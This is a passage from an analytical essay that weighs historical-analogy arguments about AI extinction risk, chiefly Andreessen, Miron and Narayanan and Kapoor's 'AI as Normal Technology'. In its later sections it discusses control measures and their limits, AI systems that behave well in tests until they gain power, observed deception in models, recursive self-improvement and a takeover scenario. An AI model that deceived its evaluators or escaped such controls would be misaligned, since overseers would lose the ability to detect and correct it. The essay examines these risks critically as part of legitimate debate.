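By 2026 Cowen was judging the danger more directly. In a February interview, The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said that theories that AI will kill us or put everyone out of work are not close to being true. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes a similar remark from the magazine The Point, that he has "never been convinced" AI will rise up and destroy the world. He still gives no numerical estimate, but these statements go further than agnosticism, so they need a supporting reason.

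In the interview, Cowen says he doesn't believe AI will ever improve itself at great speed without people steering it and putting it to use. He expects little change in the world within five years and radical change in ten to fifteen. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) cites electricity, which took the United States 40 years to distribute properly. He expects AI to spread faster than that, though not in a year or two.

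Electricity is reasonable evidence about how fast offices, hospitals and governments take up a new technology, and slow uptake gives them time to notice ordinary harms. It is much weaker evidence about a system that could do great damage before many people had adopted it. Cowen relies on his claim about human steering to answer that danger, and the history of electricity doesn't support that claim.

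The interviewers also asked about researchers who had resigned from AI companies over safety. Cowen compared them to employees in Edison's time quitting because their company had no plan to stop people from using electricity to kill. He said resigning would have been silly because it wouldn't have solved the problem. This comparison covers deliberate misuse. When asked about losing control of AI, Cowen answered that humans have never controlled the world. Nobody directs the course of history, but people could always switch off a generator, and those who fear losing control of AI fear losing the ability to switch it off.

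Cowen's own worries are mostly political. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". At DeepMind he said that strong AI would probably be good on balance, but that nobody should assume politics will cope well with so large a change: "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." He was talking about society and government, but if he applied the same reasoning to extinction, he would concede Alexander's point.

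## Economists and investors who list past alarms that proved wrong

Cowen's examples are technologies, while other writers list past warnings about technologies. They argue that because those warnings proved wrong, the warning that AI could kill everyone is probably wrong too. Such a list is evidence about the people who raise alarms rather than about the technologies.

### Marc Andreessen on moral panics

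The best-known version comes from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, which published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune*. He argues that each important invention of the modern era, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet", set off a moral panic, a contagious belief that it would "destroy the world, or society, or both". Because this wording covers both society and the world, it puts the fear that radio would ruin family life in the same category as the fear that a weapon would end the human race.

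Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a panic doesn't prove that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks a panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. He also accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. Given these concessions, the history of panics can't show whether the fear of extinction is legitimate, and he argues that point separately.

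Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view it has no goals because it is not alive and did not evolve to fight for survival, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". This argument, if correct, rules out the danger without relying on the history of electric lighting. But a machine can pursue a target without being alive, as a guided missile does, and engineers train AI systems to carry out long tasks. The people Andreessen is answering fear a system that pursues the wrong target too competently for anyone to stop it. They dispute that people would keep control of such a system, so he can't settle the question by defining AI as something people control. The argument also doesn't cover misuse, for which he relies on existing criminal law and on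 defenders with their own AI.

Borrowing a distinction from the history of Prohibition, Andreessen divides supporters of AI regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", and puts most people paid to foster alarm about AI among the bootleggers. His own interest is at least as clear, since he is an investor who profits when AI companies grow, and he closes by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. That interest doesn't refute an argument that readers can check for themselves, such as the one about toasters. It matters more for a list of examples, because readers can't see which ones the author left out.

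### The Pessimists Archive

Andreessen refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a project by the writer Louis Anslow that collects press clippings about past fears of new inventions. Its stated aim is to cure fear of new things by looking back at fear of old ones, and its supporters fund it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". Articles in its newsletter cover campaigns against beepers and the Walkman, and a century of predictions that robots would take all the jobs. Anslow's other subjects, listed in Freethink's *Louis Anslow*, include manufactured ice and a surgeon general's warning that Pac-Man could make children violent. None of these fears was about extinction, and one 1987 clipping, headlined "Students flee field as computer 'fad fades'", is about declining interest in computing rather than fear of it.

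Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, praised the Pessimists Archive for documenting alarm over electricity, bicycles and elevators. In a post that the site reprints, he wondered whether statements about AI and human extinction would one day appear there too. They might, but a collection like this includes fears because they look foolish in retrospect. The clippings are good social history, but they can't show what share of fears were foolish.

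The *Techno-Optimism Archive* (2026) is a dataset of old press reports that promised new technologies would solve major social, political and economic problems. If failed warnings show that AI is safe, failed promises like these should show that it will disappoint, which Andreessen plainly doesn't believe.

His claim that electric lighting caused this kind of panic is also doubtful. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who is himself sceptical of AI doom, looks for the origin of popular fears that technology would destroy civilisation. He finds none when trains, mass production and electric lights arrived in the late nineteenth century. The nearest thing was the "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out and industry would end with it, but it made almost no impression on the public. By his account, popular fear of a technological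 apocalypse began after the First World War and was about weapons. People did fear electric light, with good reason given the electrocutions and fires of the 1880s, but if Landau-Taylor is right, they didn't expect it to end the world.

### Jeffrey Miron's list

The Harvard economist Jeffrey Miron makes a similar argument with named forecasts. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, he begins with warnings about AI from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and others, then writes "We have heard this before" and gives six examples. The post is undated, but it calls Hinton a Nobel laureate, which places it after October 2024.

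| Forecast, as Miron gives it | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1946: nuclear weapons will destroy civilisation | Harm that has not happened |
| Automation panic, 1960s: mass unemployment | Overstated a harm |
| Ken Olsen, 1977: nobody needs a computer at home | Underestimated a technology |
| Clifford Stoll, 1995: the internet is overhyped and online commerce will never work | Underestimated a technology |
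| Paul Krugman, 1998: the internet will matter no more to the economy than the fax machine | Underestimated a technology |
| Steve Ballmer, 2007: the iPhone will not win significant market share | Underestimated a technology |

Miron concludes that "catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation". But in four of the six forecasts, Olsen, Stoll, Krugman and Ballmer predicted that a technology would matter less than it did, not that it would cause a catastrophe. If their mistakes are relevant to AI, they show that prominent people can badly underrate a new technology, which is no comfort to someone who worries that AI will be more powerful than most people expect.

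The quotations are also less reliable than the list suggests. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traces the remark by Olsen, who founded the Digital Equipment Corporation, to a 1984 book of bad predictions. The book's source was a 1982 interview with David Ahl, who had failed to win Olsen's support for building a personal computer at the company. Nobody in the exchange could find a record from 1977. Olsen later called the usual reading ridiculous, since his family used computers at home. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, he was rejecting a central computer that would run the household, down to monitoring the food supplies. If so, he was objecting to handing control to a machine, and later sales of personal computers don't refute that objection. But O'Toole also found a magazine snippet from around 1983 in which Olsen predicted that the personal computer would "fall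 flat on its face in business", so he may still belong on a list of people who underrated computers.

Stoll's column appeared in *Newsweek* on 27 February 1995 under the headline "The Internet? Bah!", according to Poynter (2015), and mocked the idea that people would soon buy books online. The fuller passage in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database shows that he dismissed as "baloney" a set of promises that included telecommuting, electronic town meetings and a more democratic government. Stoll has since admitted the mistake, calling the column a "howler" in a comment that the Houston Press quotes. But he also complained of harassment and anonymous threats online, in an extract that Gizmodo's *The Internet?* reprints. He was largely right about that harm but wrong about the benefits, which is the reverse of Miron's pattern.

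Krugman did make the forecast. Econlib (2014) quotes it from the June 1998 issue of the magazine *Red Herring*, along with his later admission that he had been wrong to doubt a coming productivity boom. It is an odd choice for Miron because the article, which Snopes says was titled "Why Most Economists' Predictions Are Wrong", blamed those errors on economists overestimating the impact of future technologies. Ballmer, who ran Microsoft, was talking down a competitor's product. People usually trace his remark to an interview with *USA Today*, but Miron attributes it to *Fortune*.

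Only two of the six examples are about harm. The automation panic is a fair example, with a long record behind it. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces the fear of machines destroying jobs back to the Luddites of the early nineteenth century, and Andreessen makes the same point at length. People who predict mass unemployment from AI have to explain why so many earlier predictions failed. But economists usually explain those failures by saying that cheaper goods leave people with more money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs, and that mechanism has no bearing on whether a machine could kill people.

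The atomic scientists' warning is the only item on Miron's list about the end of civilisation, and Miron leaves out its condition. The committee, which Albert Einstein chaired, was describing what atomic bombs would do if another war broke out. No nuclear war has followed, so the prediction is untested and has not been proved wrong.

Miron grants that this time might be different, "but we would bet against it", and doesn't say at what odds. At the start, he quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years. Someone who accepted that estimate would also bet against extinction at even odds, so Miron's conclusion is compatible with the estimate he sets out to rebut.

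### Strain and Aiyar

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, ends his June 2023 column for Project Syndicate with a list similar to Andreessen's. He expects generative AI to improve human welfare as electricity, electronics, modern transportation and the internet did. As evidence of improved welfare, he notes that the share of children who died before the age of five fell from 43% in 1800 to 4% in 2017.

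When Strain turns to extinction, he no longer relies on the past record. He argues instead that AI might find a drug that stops a future pandemic, help scientists understand volcanoes, or detect an asteroid in time, and he finds this more plausible than AI turning our nuclear weapons on us. These are forecasts about AI, close to Cowen's claim that AI will lower existential risk overall. Strain also writes that earlier worries about technology were typically about marginal effects, such as somewhat fewer jobs for workers without degrees, while the fear of AI is of a different order of magnitude. If so, the failure of the earlier worries is weak evidence about this one.

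In *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (The Economic Times, 2025), the Indian economic journalist Swaminathan Aiyar compares warnings of AI extinction to predictions of resource scarcity and nuclear winter that did not come true. He credits human ingenuity and markets for this. His main example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1980 bet with the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. Ehrlich lost in 1990.

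The bet is better evidence than a list of quotations because the two sides fixed the terms in advance and it tested an explanation. The explanation is that when a metal becomes scarce, its price rises and people mine more of it or use something else. This works because shortages arrive gradually and leave people able to respond. The bet therefore gives good reason to doubt that humanity will run out of copper, but much less reason to expect people to recover from a disaster that is fast or total.

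Aiyar's other examples are weaker. Nuclear winter was predicted to follow a nuclear war, so its absence without one doesn't count against the prediction. Aiyar also says people overcame their fear of genetic engineering, but scientists took precautions with that work. As the 2026 blog post *On AI Doom* recounts, they stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them the next year under agreed rules for containment and risk management. The work's safety record therefore can't establish whether it would have been just as safe without those rules.

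### How an alarm gets onto the list

Suppose there have been 200 public alarms about new technologies. If 10% of them proved right, 180 proved wrong, and if 60% proved right, 80 proved wrong. In either case, an author could easily find six false alarms and present the same list, so readers can't tell from the list whether 10% or 60% of alarms proved right.

Scott Alexander made a similar objection in 2024, after a social media thread recounted centuries of warnings about coffee. What he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument is that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine. Alexander replied that people have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone using past panics as a guide would have to show that needless worry is more common than neglected danger. One case drawn at random would be slight evidence of that,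 but a case someone went looking for is evidence of almost nothing, since everybody already knew that some fears are groundless. He also thought the coffee example itself was doubtful, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries in England and France did organise in them.

Alexander found the same fault on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. But one expert's mistake about what was impossible doesn't prove that superintelligent AI is coming, just as one mistaken fear of coffee doesn't prove that AI will be harmless.

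Warnings that proved right are easy to find. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report by the European Environment Agency, dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898 and the first signal about CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. A second volume, published in 2013, has a chapter on leaded petrol, which public health scientists warned about in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale. None of the three appears in Miron's list or among Andreessen's examples. But the European volumes are selective too, because their editors were looking for warnings that governments had ignored. Someone who generalised from them would conclude that alarms are nearly always right.

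The warning about CFCs was correct, but it can look false in hindsight because people acted on it. Governments agreed to phase CFCs out, manufacturers found substitutes, and the worst damage never came. In a Palladium passage about failed predictions of doom, Landau-Taylor mentions the replacement of CFCs as one of industry's successes, but that success followed the warning. People disagree about whether the year 2000 bug belongs in the same category.

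### An audit of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner examined such lists systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 health and environmental cases from books, articles and interviews in which someone had described the regulation as needless. They then compared each case with reviews by international scientific bodies or, where none existed, with national reviews and journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

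Only four of the 88 alleged false alarms proved to be false. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Critics had listed acid rain as a scare, for instance, although a 1996 US government assessment found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests.

Four out of 88 is under 5%, but that doesn't mean 95% of alarms are justified, because the definition excludes every scare that regulators ignored. It therefore leaves out the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, even though the vaccine claim was entirely false. Hansen and Tickner also favour precaution and were writing for an agency that does too. Their more useful finding is that a third of the alarms turned out to be real. Critics had listed these cases as examples of overreaction, so even people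 looking for false alarms often picked real ones.

False alarms can also do harm. One of the four was the US government's decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. About 40 million people got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

### How many past alarms were about extinction

None of these writers says what share of past alarms predicted human extinction, and in their own examples it is close to zero. The most extreme harm on Miron's list is the destruction of civilisation, and the scares over beepers and video games were about far smaller harms.

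*On AI Doom* roughly surveys the more serious candidates for earlier extinction scares. It finds that fears of the year 2000 bug were about social collapse, and that recombinant DNA never caused fears of extinction. The public, but not physicists, feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Some people expect climate change to end humanity, but climate scientists generally disagree. That leaves nuclear weapons as the only earlier technology to inspire a lasting fear of extinction that experts shared. Other surveys might add a case or two.

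Landau-Taylor's list is longer because he counts predictions that civilisation would fall. Its eight entries are the interwar fear of new weapons, three versions of nuclear doom (blast, fallout and nuclear winter), overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. If all eight count as independent failures, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 10 chance that the next such alarm is right, with an upper bound of 31%. But the three nuclear predictions were conditional on a war, and warming is still under way. Excluding these leaves four failures, which raises the estimate to 1 in 6 and the upper bound to 53%. Both rough estimates fall within Hinton's range of 10–20%, so the number of failed predictions alone is not evidence against his view.

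The result also depends on the threshold for counting a prediction as correct. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The prediction failed, but Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population. Anyone who had listened to Baldwin and expected a catastrophe would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed him as an alarmist.

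A correct prediction of extinction could never appear on any such list, because nobody would be left to add it.

### What a run of false alarms is worth

Landau-Taylor's essay is the best recent defence of this kind of argument, and it is more careful than Andreessen's or Miron's. He thinks each prediction of doom should be considered on its technical merits. His historical evidence concerns how such predictions spread. In his account, intellectuals first describe an extreme that is possible in principle. Some then argue more loosely in public that it could happen within a decade or two, and activists, journalists and novelists repeat this without the caveats. People lose interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He argues that since the First World War, public appetite for these stories has been large enough for them to flourish whether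 or not the danger is real.

If harmless technologies often cause public alarm, an alarm is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Suppose we start by thinking that 2% of technologies as powerful as AI are deadly, and that 90% of the deadly ones would cause a public alarm. If only 10% of the harmless ones would also cause one, hearing an alarm should raise our estimate of the chance that AI is deadly from 2% to about 16%. If 60% of them would, the estimate should rise only to 3%. A long run of false alarms is a reason to think the rate is closer to 60%, and so to give much less weight to the fact that many people are frightened.

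By the same arithmetic, the estimate stays at 2% if harmless technologies cause alarm just as often as deadly ones. It falls below 2% only if harmless technologies cause alarm more often, which none of these writers argues. A record of false alarms can therefore justify ignoring the alarm about AI, but that leaves us with our starting estimate, which has to be based on something other than that record. The record also doesn't weaken a specific argument about how AI might escape control, because people can examine that argument regardless of who made it.

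It also matters whose alarms failed. Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s and later helped to organise the campaign about nuclear winter, and his first failure was a good reason to check the second claim carefully. It is much weaker evidence about Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who helped to create the technology they are warning about. Forecasts from their own field are a closer comparison, and their record is mixed. Landau-Taylor recalls earlier periods when AI specialists wrongly thought general intelligence was near. *On AI Doom* examines the people now predicting catastrophe and finds them "disconcertingly right so far". Being right about how quickly AI improves is a reason to take their forecasts of progress seriously. It is weaker support for their separate claim that a sufficiently capable system would kill us, which nobody has yet been able to test.

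## Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, try to explain why people managed to live with earlier technologies, which a list of failed warnings doesn't do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that even very powerful technologies change society slowly, that people can keep control while this happens, and that AI will probably follow the same pattern.

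Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI as a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They use the word to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity mainly to show how long a new technology takes to spread. They never count past technologies or work out how often one ended in disaster. Many people still read their essay as an answer to fears of extinction. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) presents it as a challenge to "notions of AI as an existential threat" and explains that Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as akin to electricity, which makes the essay sound like an appeal to electricity's safety record.

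Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in ways that matter for extinction risk. They describe what they consider the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Someone who puts extinction at 10%, or even 40%, can agree that the median outcome is a slow transition that everyone survives. They leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. They also don't try to predict what comes after the world they describe because, they argue, nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers.

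### Forty years between the dynamo and the gains

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's wider spread, which may require new laws, habits and forms of organisation. Methods can improve very quickly without speeding up the later stages much.

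Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example, the electrification of factories, from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who installed electric power found that it saved them little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms in many industries had to find the right arrangement by experiment.

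Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. They think caution is a large part of the reason. A tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis shows why that caution is justified. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Safety also slowed the development of driverless cars. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but the cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

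This is good evidence that large economic gains can lag far behind an invention, but it rests heavily on one case. Computers and the internet get little more than a sentence saying that they also took decades. The lag also measures only benefits. People were dying from electric shocks and fires in the 1880s, near the start of those 40 years and long before electricity made factories more productive.

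Slow diffusion bears on safety less directly. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. If important uses spread slowly, small failures should come first, and institutions should have time to respond before everyone depends on the technology. The early electrical codes fit this pattern. But the history of electricity can't show whether AI's risks arise mainly from deployment. An unconnected dynamo was no danger to the public, whereas the dispute about AI is partly about whether a system could escape or do serious damage before it was in wide use.

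Narayanan and Kapoor treat the speed of AI's effects and its safety as separate questions. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, list how soon AI's effects will unfold and how prepared we are for catastrophic risks as separate topics. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) is more explicit. Their economic argument is that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion, and their safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it. They say these arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Their position therefore doesn't support inferring that AI is safe directly from the slow spread of electricity.

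### Control without solving alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think the danger is that more capable systems will acquire more power over the world and people will then lose control of them, so they want to prevent AI systems from gaining that power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means giving the system the right goals.

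The methods they propose come mostly from existing engineering:

- auditing a system before and during its use;
- monitoring it and alerting a person when it behaves unexpectedly;
- giving it only the access it needs for its task;
- making its actions reversible;
- adding circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit;
- using simpler, more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones.

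Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every AI decision, because that person soon starts approving decisions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, much as factory workers went from manual labour to running machines. They think market forces will drive most of this change, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying.

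Most of these methods have worked well on systems that don't try to get around them, but it is unclear how well they would work on a system that might. There is also less reason to trust the market than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The hardware circuits that made the Therac-20 radiation machine safe were this kind of control, and the designers of its successor left them out.

Their optimism about control also assumes that AI won't become much more capable than people who use AI. As a test, they predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, argues that both predictions are already failing. It cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI will match superforecasters by mid-2027, and an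 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than a human debater.

Neither result refutes the predictions as Narayanan and Kapoor worded them. Matching superforecasters is not outperforming them, and people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Mathematics is a bigger problem for their general view that AI will far surpass people at only a few real-world intellectual tasks. As *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out, AI has proved results that people had worked on for years, and speed alone doesn't explain that.

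### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a different argument for each of the main catastrophic risks.

| Risk | Why people should be able to manage it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Companies lose business when their products fail, and regulation fills the gaps | Driverless cars |
| Arms races | Regulators can make companies bear the cost of poor safety | Garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining, early aviation |
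| Misuse | Defenders can protect likely targets and use AI themselves | Email filters, automated software testing |
| Misalignment | A system must behave well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones | Hypothetical robots, agents in video games |

None of these arguments uses a historical frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest in their section on arms races, where they name several industries in which companies cut corners on safety until regulation stopped them. These examples show that regulation can end such a race, but not how often it does. They also give a counterexample, social media, where regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's product.

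Their comparison of four driverless car companies has a similar limit. Waymo had the strongest safety culture and led the market, while Cruise and Uber both had safety failures and gave up or sold their programmes. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo's safety contributed to its success, which is plausible. But a company whose car kills someone can lose its licence while the rest of the industry learns from the crash. The older industries also improved after people had died, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone.

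Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear power is a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not power stations, whose accidents mostly hurt the country that built them. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on leaving out military AI, and with it the kind of competition that produced nuclear weapons, the one earlier technology that experts have long feared could end humanity.

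Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They use "speculative" for a risk that may actually be zero, where research could settle whether it is. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They say a 10% risk of nuclear war is different because the uncertainty comes mostly from a future that nobody can observe yet.

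A risk that is speculative in this sense can still be substantial, since the 2% estimate for the asteroid YR4 was high enough to justify measuring it again. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also disputes the classification, arguing that AI is more like war than an asteroid because the outcome depends on billions of future decisions. Each comparison fits part of the problem, because researchers may be able to find out whether a training method produces hidden goals, but they can't measure in advance what governments and companies will choose to deploy.

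In the best-known story about misalignment, an AI takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and that its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This reply works well against a system that is obviously too literal, but much less well against one that behaves properly until it has enough power, because that system would pass the early tests. They acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as "a mere engineering problem" that better detection, inspection of a system's internals and outside safeguards can address. They may be right, but the history of adoption provides no evidence that they are.

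### The 2024 essay on extinction probabilities

A year earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had rejected the kind of calculation that an appeal to the safety record requires. They identify three ways to justify a probability. An inductive estimate uses past cases, as car insurers do. A deductive one uses a reliable model, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. A subjective one uses the forecaster's personal judgement. They argue that AI extinction has neither a suitable reference class of past cases nor a reliable model, so forecasters can only offer personal judgements, which differ by orders of magnitude.

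Narayanan and Kapoor consider three reference classes that others have proposed: animal extinctions, past upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. They think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that similarity is a matter of degree and that past breakthroughs can offer qualitative insight, but they object to turning that insight into a number and basing policy on that number.

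Narayanan and Kapoor's standard also rules out reading the record as a low base rate. If the Industrial Revolution is too unlike AI to support a risk estimate of 5%, electricity is too unlike AI to support one of 0.01%. The same objection applies to the count of zero extinctions among general-purpose technologies. An optimist who cites Narayanan and Kapoor as evidence that the historical risk is close to zero is relying on a method they reject.

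Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about reference classes is convincing if it means that no class gives a number precise enough to guide policy. Freitas-Groff's estimates support this, since they varied about tenfold depending on how inventions were counted. But the comparisons still show which assumptions an estimate depends on, so the claim goes too far if it means that they are worthless.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for theories of diffusion to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is compatible with their 2024 essay, though it may seem to contradict it, because past technologies can be a useful reference class for predicting diffusion without being useful for predicting extinction. Many technologies have spread through economies, and people can already see AI doing the same, but nobody has seen a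 technology cause human extinction.

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also examine high estimates of extinction risk more closely than low ones. They give several reasons why forecasters may exaggerate the risk, including that worried people may be more likely to take up forecasting, but set aside in a footnote the reasons forecasters might underestimate it. They explain that people use high estimates to argue for restricting freedom, so those estimates need defending. That is a defensible rule about who should justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

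One of their arguments applies to forecasters on both sides. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, but never goes below 1%. Call that floor ε. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, the floor costs the second forecaster an average of about ε² per question. The variance of each score from luck alone is about 0.1. To tell the two apart, the number of forecasts N has to make the random error, √(0.1/N), much smaller than ε². That takes on the order of

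1/ε⁴ = 1/(0.01)⁴ = 100 million forecasts.

The calculation assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, much of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than anyone will answer, so a good record on elections can't show whether someone is right to put the probability of extinction at 1% or at one in a million.

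Avoiding probabilities is harder when choosing a policy. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commented that policies should also help if the risk is high. The 2025 essay comes closer to meeting that standard by centring policy on resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Most of the measures it lists, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

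Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals involve a trade-off. They want governments to encourage competition and the open release of models, but admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They suggest going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable only if the danger seems small enough compared with the benefit, and judging this requires at least a rough, unstated estimate of probability.

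### From gradual change to a normal technology

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the inference that if AI's impacts are gradual, they are continuous with the past, and that AI is therefore normal. A change could take decades and still be unlike anything that came before. Slow adoption by hospitals and governments is evidence about those institutions and doesn't show whether AI resembles electricity.

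This objection identifies a real gap, although Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume the similarity rather than infer it from the slow pace. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their core claim is that a long chain of causes connects a gain in AI capability to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to readers who already share their view. It is hard to deny, but it is too weak to exclude a catastrophe, because people can fail to stop a disaster even when it has a long chain of causes and many points where they could intervene.

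*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is a poor name for a view that seems to allow that machines could do much of what people do within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree in their guide. They say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have conveyed their disagreement with people who think AI is exceptional.

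The most detailed criticism comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Prospect (2025) describes AI 2027 as a scenario in which AI agents become better than people at almost every task within two years. In one of its endings, AI releases a bioweapon that kills most of humanity. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues argue that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, rather than the most cautious. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, in both cases without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

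They also question the example of driverless cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the cars may have needed two decades because earlier AI learned inefficiently, and that could improve.

AI companies are the adopters that matter most in this argument. They face little regulation, their staff know how to use the newest models, and they have no factories to rebuild. If AI speeds up their research, it could help them build better AI, which would speed up research again. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The delays in electrifying factories are a poor guide to how fast it would run, since almost none of the causes of those delays apply.

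Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that recursive self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside it. A system can't improve its own code to give itself permission to run a power grid, or to get the results of a drug trial without the trial. Alexander and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to help its makers overcome such barriers, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The history of electricity can't resolve this disagreement about what a much more capable system could do.

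Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it. So even a reader who finds the normal-technology view much more convincing than its rivals can't take it as proof that the risk of extinction is small. Someone who is 80% confident in the view, and thinks the chance of extinction is zero if it is right and 25% if it is wrong, should still put the risk at 5%.

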